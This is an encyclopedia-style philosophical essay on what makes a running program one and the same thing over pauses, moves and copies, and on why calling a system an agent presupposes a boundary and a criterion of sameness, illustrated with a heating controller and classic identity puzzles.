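# Identity of a Running Computation, and Its Place in Calling Something an Agent

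## What is meant by identity, agent and running program

The identity of a running computation is a topic in metaphysics and the theory of agents. It concerns what makes a running program one thing, distinct from the hardware and the other programs around it, and what makes it the same thing an hour later or on another computer. Both questions arise when someone calls a system an *agent*, meaning a system to which people ascribe actions and goals of its own, because those actions and goals have to belong to something. An animal's skin and unbroken life usually settle what that something is, but a program has neither. An engineer can pause, move and copy a program, while the everyday phrase "the same one" developed for things that nobody could treat this way.

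### A controller on three machines

Suppose a program controls the heating of a room. It stores a target of 20 °C and a log of thermometer readings, and it switches the heater on whenever the latest reading falls below the target. It first runs on machine A. An engineer pauses it, saves its memory to a file, and resumes it from that file on machine B, where it continues with the same target and log. Some days later, she loads the same file on machine C while B is still running. Each copy now adds its own thermometer's readings to its own log, and both logs begin with the entries made on A. If people call the controller an agent because it acts to keep a room warm, it is unclear how many agents there have been.

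People use "the program" to mean several things, which obscures part of the problem. Strictly, the *program* is the abstract instructions, which somebody could print in a book. A *run* is one execution of those instructions, with a start and a sequence of states. The *machine* is the hardware that carries out the execution. Hardware *implements* a computation when it stands in the right relation to it, though what that relation is remains disputed.

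The example contains one program and three machines. The number of runs is less clear, since it depends on whether the pause ended the run on A or only interrupted it. The engineer could know the state of every memory cell at every moment and still have to decide which it did. None of these counts obviously determines the number of agents.

### Identity and likeness

*Identity*, which philosophers also call numerical identity, is the relation each thing has to itself and to nothing else. *Qualitative sameness* is the sharing of properties. The memories of machines B and C, each taken at the moment the controller started there, matched bit for bit. They were qualitatively the same to a very high degree, but they were still two memories. Unlike identity, qualitative sameness comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* gives the example that two poodles share more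 properties than a poodle and a Great Dane do.

The definition just given is circular, because "nothing else" means "nothing that is not identical with it". Logicians live with this and describe identity by its formal properties:

- It is reflexive: a = a.
- It is symmetric: if a = b, then b = a.
- It is transitive: if a = b and b = c, then a = c.

Many other relations, such as "has the same shape as", have all of these properties. Identity also obeys *Leibniz's law*, which distinguishes it from them: if a is b, then whatever is true of a is true of b. Simons (1998), in *Identity of indiscernibles*, notes that writers also use the name for the converse principle, that things alike in all respects are one thing. Philosophers widely accept the first principle as a truth of logic but have often rejected the second, so "Leibniz's law" always means the first here.

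In practice, people mostly use the law in reverse, to show that if something is true of a but not of b, then a and b are distinct. At noon on Friday the controller on B logs 18.4 °C and the controller on C logs 16.9 °C, so the one running on B is not the one running on C. By transitivity, they cannot both be the one that ran on A, which is why copying is a hard case.

The law applies to things, not to their names. "Hesperus" has eight letters and "Phosphorus" has ten, yet both are names of the planet Venus. This is no contradiction, because the number of letters is a property of the word. Likewise, a process may have one label in the engineer's notes and another in the operating system. Failing to find a difference between things also doesn't establish that they are identical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a language in which nobody can distinguish people with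 equal incomes. In that language, "has the same income as" would satisfy every formal test for identity, yet it would still hold between different people. Similarly, a monitoring tool that records only the program's version and target temperature can't distinguish B from C.

### One thing at a moment, one thing over time

Suppose the controller is running on A at noon. Asking whether it includes the thermometer, the heater, or a log on a separate disk is asking what belongs to one thing at a moment, which philosophers call a synchronic question. Asking whether the controller on B is the one that ran on A last week is asking when a thing persists, which is a diachronic question. E. J. Lowe, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites on this point, considers it an error to conclude that there are two kinds of identity. The relation is the same in both cases, but an answer to one question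 may leave the other open. For example, a complete list of the controller's parts at noon on Monday doesn't settle whether it persists through a pause.

Persistence raises a separate puzzle, because things change over time and Leibniz's law seems to rule that out. Shumener's *Identity* describes a woman, Amelia, who has 100,000 hairs at 11:59 and 99,999 at 12:01. The earlier Amelia has a property that the later one lacks, so by the law they should be two people. The controller's log grows with every reading, so by the same reasoning no controller would last longer than a minute.

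The controller's log has 400 entries on Monday and 500 on Tuesday, which seems to give one controller contradictory properties. The usual reply is to include the date in the property. The controller then has the property *having 400 entries on Monday* on both days, so there is no contradiction. But we still need a rule for identifying which of Tuesday's things is Monday's controller, and this reply doesn't provide one.

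### Rules for sameness and nouns for counting

A *criterion of identity* is a rule stating when a and b, both of a given kind, are one and the same. For example, set A is set B if and only if they have the same members. For persons, one candidate Shumener lists is psychological continuity between the earlier person and the later one.

Gottlob Frege, the German logician who brought the notion into philosophy in 1884, used a form that suits running programs well. The direction of one line is the direction of another if and only if the lines are parallel. The rule settles the identity of directions by a relation between lines, which are a different sort of thing. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the stretches of execution on machines A, B and C. A criterion for agents could then have this form, with x and y standing for stretches of execution:

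> the agent of x = the agent of y if and only if R(x, y)

The number of agents depends on the relation R. There has been one agent if R is "executes the same program as", and three if R is "takes place on the same machine as". R must be reflexive, symmetric and transitive, as identity is, which rules out mere resemblance. For example, a first log may agree with a second in nine entries out of ten, and the second with a third, while the first and third agree in fewer. A rule of this form also does not define what an agent is, because many different things could play the part of "the agent of x" and satisfy it.

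Which rule applies depends on what one is counting. Frege's example was a pack of cards. It is one pack but fifty-two cards, so the question "how many?" has no answer on its own. A *kind term* is a noun that fixes what to count and when to stop, such as "ship" or "process". Philosophers call it a "sortal", a word that John Locke coined in 1690 and Peter Strawson revived in 1959. In Strawson's account, a sortal supplies a principle for distinguishing and counting the particulars it applies to. Most philosophers who use the term deny that "thing", "object" and "entity" are sortals. Nobody can count the things in a server room without a narrower noun, such as "rack", "disk" or "screw".

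The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sortals* shows that usage of the term varies, and some writers require less of a sortal than Strawson did. David Wiggins held that a noun can give us a way of telling its instances apart without always giving a definite count. For example, the Pope's crown is made of crowns, so there is no definite answer to how many crowns he is wearing. Wiggins included "machine" among such nouns, so the phrase "three machines" may not express a definite count.

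It is not obvious whether "agent" is a kind term in any of these senses. Michael Dummett observed that someone who can always recognise a book may still not have learned what makes a book here and a book there the same book. For example, a librarian may count two copies of a novel as two books and a critic may count them as one, though both know what a book is. Similarly, someone could have an excellent test for whether a system is an agent and still not know whether B and C hold one agent or two.

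### What a theory is committed to

Talking about agents may also commit a speaker to the existence of more things than they intend. The American philosopher W. V. Quine proposed a test for such commitments in *On What There Is* (1948). He argued that names are a poor guide to what a person must take to exist, since one can deny that there is a Pegasus without there being a Pegasus to deny. He looked instead at bound variables, the logician's counterpart of words such as "something" and "everything", and summarised the test as "to be is, purely and simply, to be the value of a variable". A theory's *ontological commitment*, meaning what must exist if the theory is true, consists of exactly the entities that its bound variables must range over for its statements to be true.

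"Some dogs are white" requires that there be white dogs. It does not require a further entity, whiteness. "Some zoological species are cross-fertile" does require species, abstract as they are, at least until somebody finds a paraphrase that avoids them. Two reports on the controller differ in a similar way:

- There is an x such that x is a controller, x ran on A, and x ran on B.
- There is an x and there is a y such that x is a controller that ran on A, y is a controller that ran on B, and y started with the log that x had left.

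The first is true only if one thing ran on both machines, while the second leaves open whether x and y are the same thing. An engineer who needs only the second can use it to run her building without a theory of persistence. Quine held that the test shows what must exist for a doctrine to be true, and that whether it does exist is a separate question.

His slogan "no entity without identity" adds a condition on what we may accept. He had already used the idea in his 1948 paper to make fun of merely possible beings, asking whether the possible fat man in that doorway and the possible bald man in that doorway are one possible man or two. If nothing could count as an answer, Quine saw no sense in talking about such men. Greimann (2018), in *Are Quine's criteria of adequacy for individuations unduly restrictive?*, considers several readings of the slogan and settles on one about meaning. On this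 reading, the conditions for being the same must be clear, because without them we have not understood the noun, but we don't need a procedure that decides every case. Learning "water" only requires learning when "this is water" is true, while learning "apple" also requires learning when this apple is a different one from that one.

Donald Davidson suggested that events are identical if and only if they have the same causes and effects. Quine rejected this as circular, because causes and effects are themselves events, so the rule presupposes that we can already tell events apart. An identity rule for agents that mentioned other agents would be circular in the same way.

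Greimann objects that nothing meets this standard. Ordinary bodies have vague boundaries. Quine replaced them with the contents of regions of space-time, whose identity he traced back through points and coordinates to sets, but the rule for identifying pure sets refers to their members, which are also sets. If Greimann is right, agents are no worse off than tables and numbers, which also lack a perfectly non-circular criterion. His objection does not affect the milder demand that anyone who claims there was one agent on three machines, or three agents, should be able to explain what would have made the other count correct.

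### An abstraction for whom?

So far, the number of controllers has depended on somebody's choice of a noun and a relation R. Many people who think the world is entirely physical are content with this. They hold that an agent is an abstraction, a convenient way of grouping many physical events and ignoring the rest. Rocks are also abstractions in this sense, and people generally don't find them mysterious.

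A contributor to LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning and AI, asked for whom an agent is an abstraction on this view. Someone has to group the events, ignore the details and find the result convenient, and that someone looks very much like an agent. We would then be explaining "agent" in terms of "abstraction" and "abstraction" in terms of "agent". Another contributor asked why a poem such as the *Odyssey*, which is also an abstraction, does not raise the same problem. It does, but the poem is different from whoever does the abstracting, so we can postpone the question of what an agent is. We can't postpone it when an agent is the thing we are trying to explain. The view therefore looks circular, and this remains a problem unless someone can define abstraction without mentioning an agent or show that this kind of circularity is harmless.

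## Why a system must be picked out before it can be called an agent

If actions and goals must belong to something, then anyone who calls a system an agent arguably needs a prior idea of which thing it is and when it is still the same one. The argument goes as follows:

1. Calling a system an agent means ascribing actions and goals to it, and these relate what the system puts out to what it takes in.
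2. A system has inputs and outputs only relative to a boundary between it and its surroundings.
3. Pursuing a goal takes time, so whoever ascribes the pursuit must be able to identify the same system again later.
4. Therefore, ascribing agency to a system presupposes its identity, both at a moment and over time.

When the heater comes on in the controller's room, that is only an event until somebody takes it to be the controller's response to a reading of 19.8 °C. A complete physical description of the room would include the current in the thermometer's wire but would not mark it as an input. The current is an input to the system at the end of the wire, and somebody has to say where that system begins.

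The premise about time is easier to doubt, because a goal could be a disposition that the controller has at a single instant. But a disposition to switch the heater on if the reading falls below 20 °C still concerns the same controller before and after the reading. If one system received the reading and an unrelated system happened to close the switch, neither would have the disposition.

### Individuality as a condition for agency

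Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, developed a version of this argument for cognitive science and robotics. They set three conditions for agency:

- *Individuality*: the system is distinct from its environment and draws this distinction itself.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is the active source of some of its exchanges with the environment, though not necessarily all the time.
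- *Normativity*: the system regulates these exchanges by a goal or norm of its own, so it can succeed or fail.

Barandiaran and colleagues consider three conditions necessary, and together sufficient, for a minimal kind of agency: the system is an individual, it is the source of the activity, and the activity follows the system's own norm. A person with a Parkinson's tremor is an individual and the source of the movement, but the movement follows no norm. A kitten warmed by its mother is an individual whose own norm is being satisfied, but the mother is the one acting. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions. Gas in a container meets none, because only the container holds it together. They conclude that individuality is a precondition for the other two, since without an individual nothing could be the source of an action or have a norm.

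They also require the system to draw its own boundary. An observer can group a table, a pen, a computer and a lamp as a "workplace", but nothing in these objects separates them from the rest of the office. If an agent needs an observer to mark it off, and the observer is also an agent, then the observer needs another observer, and so on without end. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) repeats this regress argument. The argument resembles the earlier worry about who does the abstracting if agents are abstractions.

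Barandiaran and colleagues use living cells to stop the regress. A cell is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and each would run down if isolated. The environment consists of the processes outside the network that affect it and that it affects. These dependencies determine the boundary, so no observer has to choose it. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that habits or patterns of brain activity might form such networks too. The heating controller doesn't seem to form one, because its heater and stored file would each last without the other.

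However, the regress shows only that some agents must have boundaries of their own. If an engineer is such an agent, she can draw a boundary around her controller without anyone first drawing one around her. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Barandiaran and colleagues quote, wrote that people accord artefacts their identity, while organisms own theirs. The regress does not show whether a system with an accorded identity can be a genuine agent.

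The account also implies that individuality can't be complete before agency begins. A bacterium that stopped seeking food would die, so it remains an individual partly by acting. Barandiaran and colleagues accept this and say that agents continually define themselves through their actions. Agency still depends on individuality conceptually, because we can't describe the swimming as the bacterium's own action without saying what the bacterium is.

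Their account also supports the premise about time. They note that a snapshot of an organism shows only a dead organisation, and that regulation requires a delay between a disturbance and the response to it. Amahury J. (2026) likewise argues in *A Matter of Time* that biological self-maintenance necessarily extends over time, because the constraints that sustain an organism act, decay and regenerate at different rates. The controller maintains no part of itself, but its heating cycle also has phases: the reading drops, the heater comes on, the room warms and the heater goes off.

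### Four identity conditions

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, divide the presupposed identity into four conditions:

- **Identifiability:** at a given moment, an observer can say what the agent is and is not. This requires a clear criterion, a way to check whether a system meets it, and a causal distinction between the agent and its surroundings. For example, the engineer must be able to tell the controller's log entries from those of a backup tool.
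- **Continuity:** the agent keeps its identity over time within a single run, even if only briefly. It must also be able to change, because Perrier and Bennett don't regard an immutable system as an agent. The controller has continuity if it is the same from one reading to the next.
- **Persistence:** the agent keeps its identity across separate runs, and small disturbances don't dissolve it or change it radically. The controller has persistence if restarting it from its file brings back the same controller.
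- **Consistency:** descriptions of the agent do not contradict one another, and its actions fit its objectives and intentions. A record that gave the target as both 20 °C and 15 °C at the same moment would violate this.

Perrier and Bennett call these conditions necessary but not sufficient for agency. A filing cabinet, for example, has clear edges and lasts for years, but it doesn't act. In their account, the identity of human agents depends on bodies and unified minds, and that of corporations depends on stable institutions such as the law. They doubt that language model agents, in which software gives a language model instructions, memory and tools, reliably meet the conditions.

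Of the four requirements, the argument from inputs, outputs and time directly supports identifiability and continuity. But it gives no reason why an agent must survive the end of a run. A controller that ran for only one afternoon could still have kept a room warm during that time. Persistence is necessary only if the goals we ascribe to the agent outlast a run. The consistency requirement combines a rule of logic, that no true description contains a contradiction, with a standard of conduct, that agents act in line with their intentions. People often fail to meet that standard and are still agents.

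### Three boundaries around one controller

Suppose the controller is running on machine A. We could draw the boundary around the running program alone, around the program and the heater, or around the program, the heater and the engineer who looks after them. The physical events are the same in each case.

| What is inside | Inputs | Outputs | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running program | Thermometer readings, new targets from the engineer | On and off signals | Keep the readings from falling below the target |
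| Running program and heater | Thermometer readings, new targets, electricity | Heat | Keep the room from getting colder than the target |
| Running program, heater and engineer | Thermometer readings, electricity, complaints from the occupants, energy prices | Heat, replies to the occupants | Keep the occupants comfortable at a reasonable cost |

If the heater jams, an agent that includes the heater has malfunctioned, but an agent that is only the running program has sent the right signal, and the fault is in its environment.

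Now suppose the engineer lowers the target to 18 °C because energy prices have risen. If she is not part of the agent, someone else has changed its goal, but if she is, the agent has kept its goal and changed its means.

The boundary also affects what can persist through a move. When she moves the saved file to machine B, which may control a different heater, the running program arguably moves with it. If the system includes the old heater, at most part of it moves.

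### Whether any boundary will do

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame, meaning a set of choices about where the system's boundary lies, which causal variables to use, which goals count as meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. They consider each choice arbitrary.

To show that boundaries vary, they cite the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Learning programs raise the same problem. If a neural network processes a program's observations, we can draw the boundary around the whole network or only its last few layers. They also cite work showing that this choice can change which policy, or rule for choosing actions, is optimal.

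The examples suggest that we can talk about agency without first finding the one correct boundary, because each row of the table gives a usable account of the controller. This does not prove that the choice between reasonable boundaries is arbitrary, since some may still be better than others. A boundary around the program and the heater, for example, seems better than one around the heater and half of the thermometer.

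Abel and colleagues still need a boundary of some kind. They concede that individuality may differ from the other properties, because it selects the system in question. They define agency as the combination of the other properties, given a choice of boundary. This preserves the argument's conclusion in a weaker form.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective. This goes too far when applied to the boundary. A car's speed depends on the reference frame, but it is definite within any given frame. Likewise, once we fix the controller's boundary, the jammed heater is definitely inside or outside it. The objection has more force against the choice of which goals count as meaningful. Physics has rules for converting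 speeds between frames, while Abel and colleagues leave the mathematics of their frames to future work.

Kagan and colleagues propose a test based on a system's internal workings, in which an agent must be able to change how it transforms information as a result of its own past activity. This test also needs a boundary between the incoming information and the system that transforms it. The controller fails on its own because it applies one fixed rule. The controller and the engineer together would presumably pass, because she learns from the occupants' complaints and changes the settings.

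### Letting prediction choose the system

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett offered another way to decide what is an agent. In the *intentional stance*, an observer ignores a system's physical details and predicts its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) summarises the idea as saying that we should interpret a system as an agent if this predicts its behaviour better than the physical stance, which uses the laws governing its parts. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) quotes Dennett's clarification that his definition requires only that we can explain and predict such a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, not that it really has them.

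This suggests an objection to the priority argument. Perhaps we don't need to pick out a system first, because we could try many boundaries and keep the one for which attributing goals gives the best predictions. Ascribing agency would then select the system. Abel and colleagues suggest that the intentional stance could be a principle for choosing frames in this way.

Talking about goals adds little when the system is the running program alone, because anyone who has read its one rule can already predict its signals. It helps much more when the system includes the engineer. If we know that she wants the occupants to be comfortable, we can predict that she will raise the target after a week of complaints, which nobody could work out from the physics of her brain. This gain in prediction may be a reason to call the larger system the agent.

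Each time we try calling something an agent, we are considering a candidate system with its own inputs and outputs, even though the objection is right that we may settle on a boundary only after trying. For one candidate we would predict signals, and for another we would predict heat and replies to complaints, so we can't rank them by predictive success until we decide which outcomes we want to predict.

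The same assumption is explicit in formal versions of the stance. Biehl and Virgo replace the test of prediction with a test of consistency. A system passes if its internal states could represent beliefs that it updates correctly, and if its actions are optimal given those beliefs and some goal. They say we may first need to explain how to obtain a candidate system from the universe, for instance by defining an individual or a boundary. They then consider only a type of machine that already has inputs, internal states and outputs.

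McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, also begin with fixed sets of inputs and outputs. They describe a system by its policy, which gives the probabilities of its outputs for any history of inputs and outputs. A reading attributes to the system a goal and beliefs about its environment, and it fits if the policy is the best way to achieve that goal when those beliefs are taken as true. They prove that every system has at least one fitting reading, though it may be trivial, and that most have many. Every candidate boundary would therefore give a system with a fitting reading, so the existence of one can't be used to choose a boundary.

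McGregor and colleagues also build re-identification into their treatment of time, because their definition of a policy specifies which new policy continues the old one after each step. They prove that if a reading fits the old policy, a suitably updated reading fits the new one. They can use this result to follow a system's ascribed beliefs from step to step only because the definition links the two policies.

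### Discovering agents by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure for finding agents without anyone naming them in advance. It defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the ice makes it slip the wrong way with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The procedure has four steps:

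1. List the variables, which here are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Give each one a *mechanism*, which specifies how it depends on the others. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule.
2. Change one variable or mechanism, hold all but one of the others fixed, and see whether the remaining one responds. Draw an arrow if it does. For example, if the cheese is now usually on the left and the mouse can learn this over repeated trials, its decision rule changes.
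3. Cut causal links to separate ends from means. If position no longer affects whether the mouse gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so position was only a means. The mouse still adapts to the location of the cheese although getting it leads to nothing further in the model, and it stops adapting if its choice has no effects.
4. Label the choice a decision and getting the cheese a utility, meaning something valued for its own sake. Assign decisions and utilities linked in this way to the same agent.

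Kenton and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, the procedure recovers the correct decisions, utilities and agents. Identifying the agent is now the result of an experiment, which seems to reverse the priority argument, but somebody must first supply the variables. They advise using only variables that one can measure and change, among other things, but give no method for finding them. They acknowledge that what counts as a decision depends on which other variables are in the model.

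One example is a model that includes a blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer and the correctness of its readings. In this model, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. If the blueprint is left out of the model, the thermometer becomes the decision.

The choice of variables can also change the number of agents. In one machine-learning design, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" estimates how good they are. A detailed model of this design contains two agents and a coarser one contains only one, and Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate. The procedure can also miscount agents. When a person and a robot share one utility, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge is a mistake.

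Another objection is that physical systems do not come divided into ordinary variables and mechanisms. Nothing in a brain or a computer is labelled as the policy. Kenton and colleagues show how to make this division when a situation repeats. In their example, a program repeatedly chooses between options and receives rewards, and its policy in the second round depends on what happened in the first. They remove the first round's choice and reward from the model and merge each mechanism in the first round with its counterpart in the second. This answers part of the objection, but it assumes that the choices and rewards are already known. Merging the two policies also treats the chooser as the same in both rounds.

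Whether we call the heating controller an agent can depend on where we draw the system's boundary. Kenton and colleagues consider a thermostat whose heater someone has altered to cool the room. The existing thermostat would keep working as before, so by their definition it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. By the same test, our controller is not an agent on its own, but the controller together with the engineer who wrote and maintains its program may be one.

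### The priority claim that survives

The evidence doesn't support the strong claim that we must know a system's one correct boundary before we can call it an agent. Several boundaries can be reasonable, predictive success can help us choose between them, and organisms partly maintain their boundaries by acting.

Calling something an agent does at least require a boundary and a rule for when the system is still the same. Abel and colleagues include a boundary in their frames, the intentional stance has to be applied to candidate systems, and Kenton and colleagues need variables. "The controller is an agent" is therefore incomplete, just as "how many?" is incomplete when asked of a pack of cards without saying whether to count cards or suits. Anyone who wants agency to be independent of observers needs a boundary that the system itself provides, either through the mutual dependence that Barandiaran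 and colleagues describe or through statistical patterns in its behaviour.

The rule for sameness only has to cover the time the goal requires. If the controller's goal is to warm the room after one cold reading, it must remain the same controller for perhaps ten minutes. If its goal is to use less energy this winter than last, it must remain the same controller through every pause and move in between.

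## Why a physical object does not settle which thing the agent is

The simplest way to get both a boundary and a rule for sameness is to say that the agent is the physical object that runs the computation. While the controller runs on machine A, that object is a circuit board with a processor and some memory chips. The board has edges, so anyone can point to what is inside it, and it stays the same board from one thermometer reading to the next.

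Identifying the agent with a physical object works well enough for a controller that runs for one afternoon on one machine. It becomes difficult when the engineer replaces parts, when we ask what the board and the run could each survive, and when we try to say exactly where the board ends. Philosophers have already studied most of these problems for ships, statues and clouds, and the same problems apply to computers with little change.

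### Replaced parts

The ancient historian Plutarch reported that the Athenians preserved Theseus's ship by replacing its planks as they decayed, until none of the originals remained. Philosophers argued over whether it was still the same ship. The engineer may likewise replace machine A's memory one year, its power supply the next, and eventually its processor.

If an agent is strictly its matter, it stops existing as soon as any of that matter is replaced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Material Constitution* retells a joke by the Greek playwright Epicharmus, in which a debtor argues that he owes nothing because his matter has changed since the loan, so he is not the man who borrowed the money. The creditor hits him, and when the debtor protests, the creditor replies that the man who struck him no longer exists either. We can hold an agent responsible for what it did last month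 only if it can outlast some of its matter.

Allowing the machine to survive gradual replacement leads to a problem that Thomas Hobbes described in *The Ship of Theseus*, a passage from his *Elements of Philosophy* (1655). Suppose that workers gradually replace every plank of Theseus's ship, and somebody keeps the old planks and puts them back together in the same order. The repaired ship seems to be Theseus's ship, because ships survive repairs. The reassembled ship also seems to be Theseus's ship, because ships survive being in pieces for a while. If both are identical to the original, then by transitivity they are identical to each other, even though they float in different places. The same problem would arise if a technician kept every part removed from machine A and built a second computer out of them.

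Hobbes replied that the answer depends on which name we use for the thing. "Water" is a name for matter, so the water in a cloud is the same water that was in the sea. A city remains the same as long as its acts come from the same institution, whoever lives there. He took "ship" to mean matter in a certain shape, and concluded that a ship with none of its original matter is numerically another ship. He called a ship with only some new planks partly the same, which can't mean identity in the strict sense because strict identity has no degrees.

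On this view, "machine" is probably like "ship", so the technician's reassembled computer is machine A. But a controller seems more like a city. The same rule and log produce its signals whichever memory chips they are stored on, and the occupants wouldn't think a new chip meant a new controller. Hobbes's reply may settle which computer is machine A, but it weakens the connection between the machine and the agent.

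A defender of the physical proposal could adopt the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm's view that no object survives the loss of any part. On this view, the repaired ship is strictly a successor of the old one, and it is "the same ship" only in a loose sense. This is consistent, but it means that machine A ceases to exist when it loses a single atom. A goal that takes all winter would then belong to a long series of short-lived objects. We would need a rule for which objects belong in the series, and that rule, not the matter, would determine which thing the agent is.

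### Two things in one place

Suppose that nobody ever replaces a part. The agent may still be something other than the matter. On Monday a sculptor buys a lump of clay, and on Tuesday she shapes it into a statue of David. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the puzzle as an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The statue did not exist on Monday.
2. The clay did exist on Monday.
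3. By Leibniz's law, if one of them existed on Monday and the other did not, the statue is not the clay.
4. Therefore, the statue is not the clay, although on Tuesday they fill exactly the same space.

They also differ in what they can survive, since squashing would destroy the statue but not the clay.

The board of machine A similarly sat in a cupboard before anyone started the controller, so the board existed when the run did not. The argument about Monday does not distinguish the run from the board's electrical state, meaning the charges in particular memory cells, because that state began when the run did. But an operating system can move the log from one block of memory to another while the controller is running. The run could survive such a move, while the state of those particular cells could not. If so, the run and the electrical state are distinct even on a day when the operating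 system moves nothing.

The most popular response is to accept the conclusion and say that the clay *constitutes* the statue without being identical to it. Critics object that two material things can't be in the same place, and that if each weighs ten pounds, together they should weigh twenty. Defenders reply that the statue and the clay share their parts, so adding their weights would count those parts twice. Adding the weight of a wall's bricks to the weight of its molecules would be the same mistake. The run on machine A likewise adds no weight to the board, and it can be distinct from the board while still being entirely physical.

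The source of the difference is harder to explain. On Tuesday the statue and the clay match atom for atom, yet only the clay can survive squashing. Their histories might explain this, but Allan Gibbard described a case in which the histories are the same. A sculptor makes the two halves of a statue separately and then joins them, creating a statue, Goliath, and a new piece of clay, Lumpl, at the same moment. The next day he smashes both to bits. A computational version would be a disposable controller with the heating rule wired into its circuit, which runs from the moment its last wire is soldered until it is crushed.

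Some philosophers conclude that there is only one object, under two descriptions. David Lewis proposed that "could survive squashing" expresses a different property depending on which name it is applied to. It concerns what might happen to relevantly similar lumps when applied to "Lumpl", and to relevantly similar statues when applied to "Goliath". Both of our judgements can then be true of a single object without violating Leibniz's law. *The non-identity of a material thing and its matter* (Fine, 2003) argues that this kind of defence has intolerable consequences for how language works. It also points to differences that don't concern what could happen. For example, Goliath may be Romanesque although Lumpl is not.

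Even if Lewis is right, his view does little to help the physical proposal. The disposable controller's circuit and its run would be one thing, but whether that thing could survive a power cut would still depend on whether we called it a circuit or a run.

### Too many pieces of matter

The proposal also assumes that there is one piece of matter to point to. The philosopher Peter Unger argued in 1980 that there are always far too many. Lewis (1999), in *Many, but almost one*, explains the problem using a cloud. A cloud is a swarm of droplets that thins out gradually, so many slightly different collections of droplets qualify equally well as the cloud. There seems to be exactly one cloud, but there are many if every collection counts, and none if they are all ruled out because no collection qualifies better than the others.

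Unger, in *The Mental Problems of the Many*, stresses that the problem doesn't depend on vagueness about how many droplets a cloud needs. One collection might include a droplet on the far left but exclude one on the far right, while another does the reverse. Both have the same number of droplets and could have the same mass and volume. If there were thirty such borderline droplets and each collection included fifteen of them, there would be 155,117,520 candidates for being the cloud.

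Machine A also has an edge of this sort. Dust settles on the board, its metal contacts corrode, and electrons enter and leave through the thermometer's wire. If the controller is a piece of matter, millions of overlapping pieces qualify equally well. Unlike the running program and the program together with its heater, these candidates have practically the same inputs, outputs and goal, so we can't choose among them by asking what each one does.

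Unger originally concluded that there are no clouds. Lewis gave two less drastic replies, which de Sa (2014) summarises in *Lewis vs Lewis on the problem of the many*, using a cat as the example. The first is that only one of the candidates is a cat, though it is indeterminate which. The second is that all of them are cats, but we ordinarily count them as one because they are almost identical. De Sa argues against the first and defends the second.

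Counting in this way works for dust on a circuit board, but not for larger differences. *The Problem of the Many* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) discusses Lewis's example of a house with an attached garage. It may be unclear whether the garage is part of the house, but there is clearly one house. Yet the building with the garage and the building without it are not almost identical, since one may be much larger and colder. Likewise, machine A with its external disk is not almost identical to machine A without it, because only the first contains the log. We could instead count two things as separate only if they have no part in common, which gives one house and one machine. But people sometimes count overlapping things separately, as when someone knows three ways to the office that all begin at the same front door.

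Unger thinks the problem is worse for agents than for clouds. Suppose he decides to imagine a cat, a dog or a horse, and has no strong preference. If billions of overlapping bodies in his chair each make a free choice, it would be an astonishing coincidence for them all to choose the dog. If they choose differently, it is a mystery why his one hand writes "dog". He calls this the problem of too many real choosers. He suggests taking more seriously the view that a person is a non-physical mind, though he admits he can't yet believe it.

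His argument works only if the choices are independent of one another. But the candidates share nearly all of the brain and differ by a few particles that presumably play no part in choosing. Someone who thinks choices depend on what the brain does would expect every candidate to choose alike. The controller is an easier case, because its candidates share the circuit that switches the heater and can't send conflicting signals. The only difficulty there is how to count, and almost-identity handles that reasonably well where the candidates differ by a few atoms.

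### Exchanging two particles

Quantum theory makes it less straightforward to identify a piece of matter by listing its particles. On that approach, the same matter would be the same particles, and a criterion of identity for particles would support one for everything larger.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity and Individuality in Quantum Theory* (2000) explains the difficulty with two particles of one type and two boxes. In classical physics there are two ways to have one particle in each box, because exchanging the particles gives a new arrangement. In quantum physics an exchange gives nothing new. Particles that follow Bose–Einstein statistics can also share a box, while those that follow Fermi–Dirac statistics, such as electrons, can't share a state, which the boxes represent here. If every arrangement is equally likely, the chances come out differently:

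| Statistics | Both in the left box | Both in the right box | One in each | Chance of one in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 1 way | 1 way | 2 ways | 1/2 |
| Bose–Einstein | 1 way | 1 way | 1 way | 1/3 |
| Fermi–Dirac | none | none | 1 way | 1 |

No measurement could reveal that two particles of the same kind, such as two electrons, had changed places. The mathematician Hermann Weyl made this point by remarking that one can't demand an alibi of an electron. Some physicists and philosophers have inferred that these particles are not individuals, so that it makes no sense to ask which is which, or even whether one of them is identical to itself. In *Identity in physics*, French and Krause (2006) describe both this view and the view that particles are individuals like books and tables, and find drawbacks in each. They also develop a set theory in which a collection can have a definite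 number of members even though nobody can label or order them.

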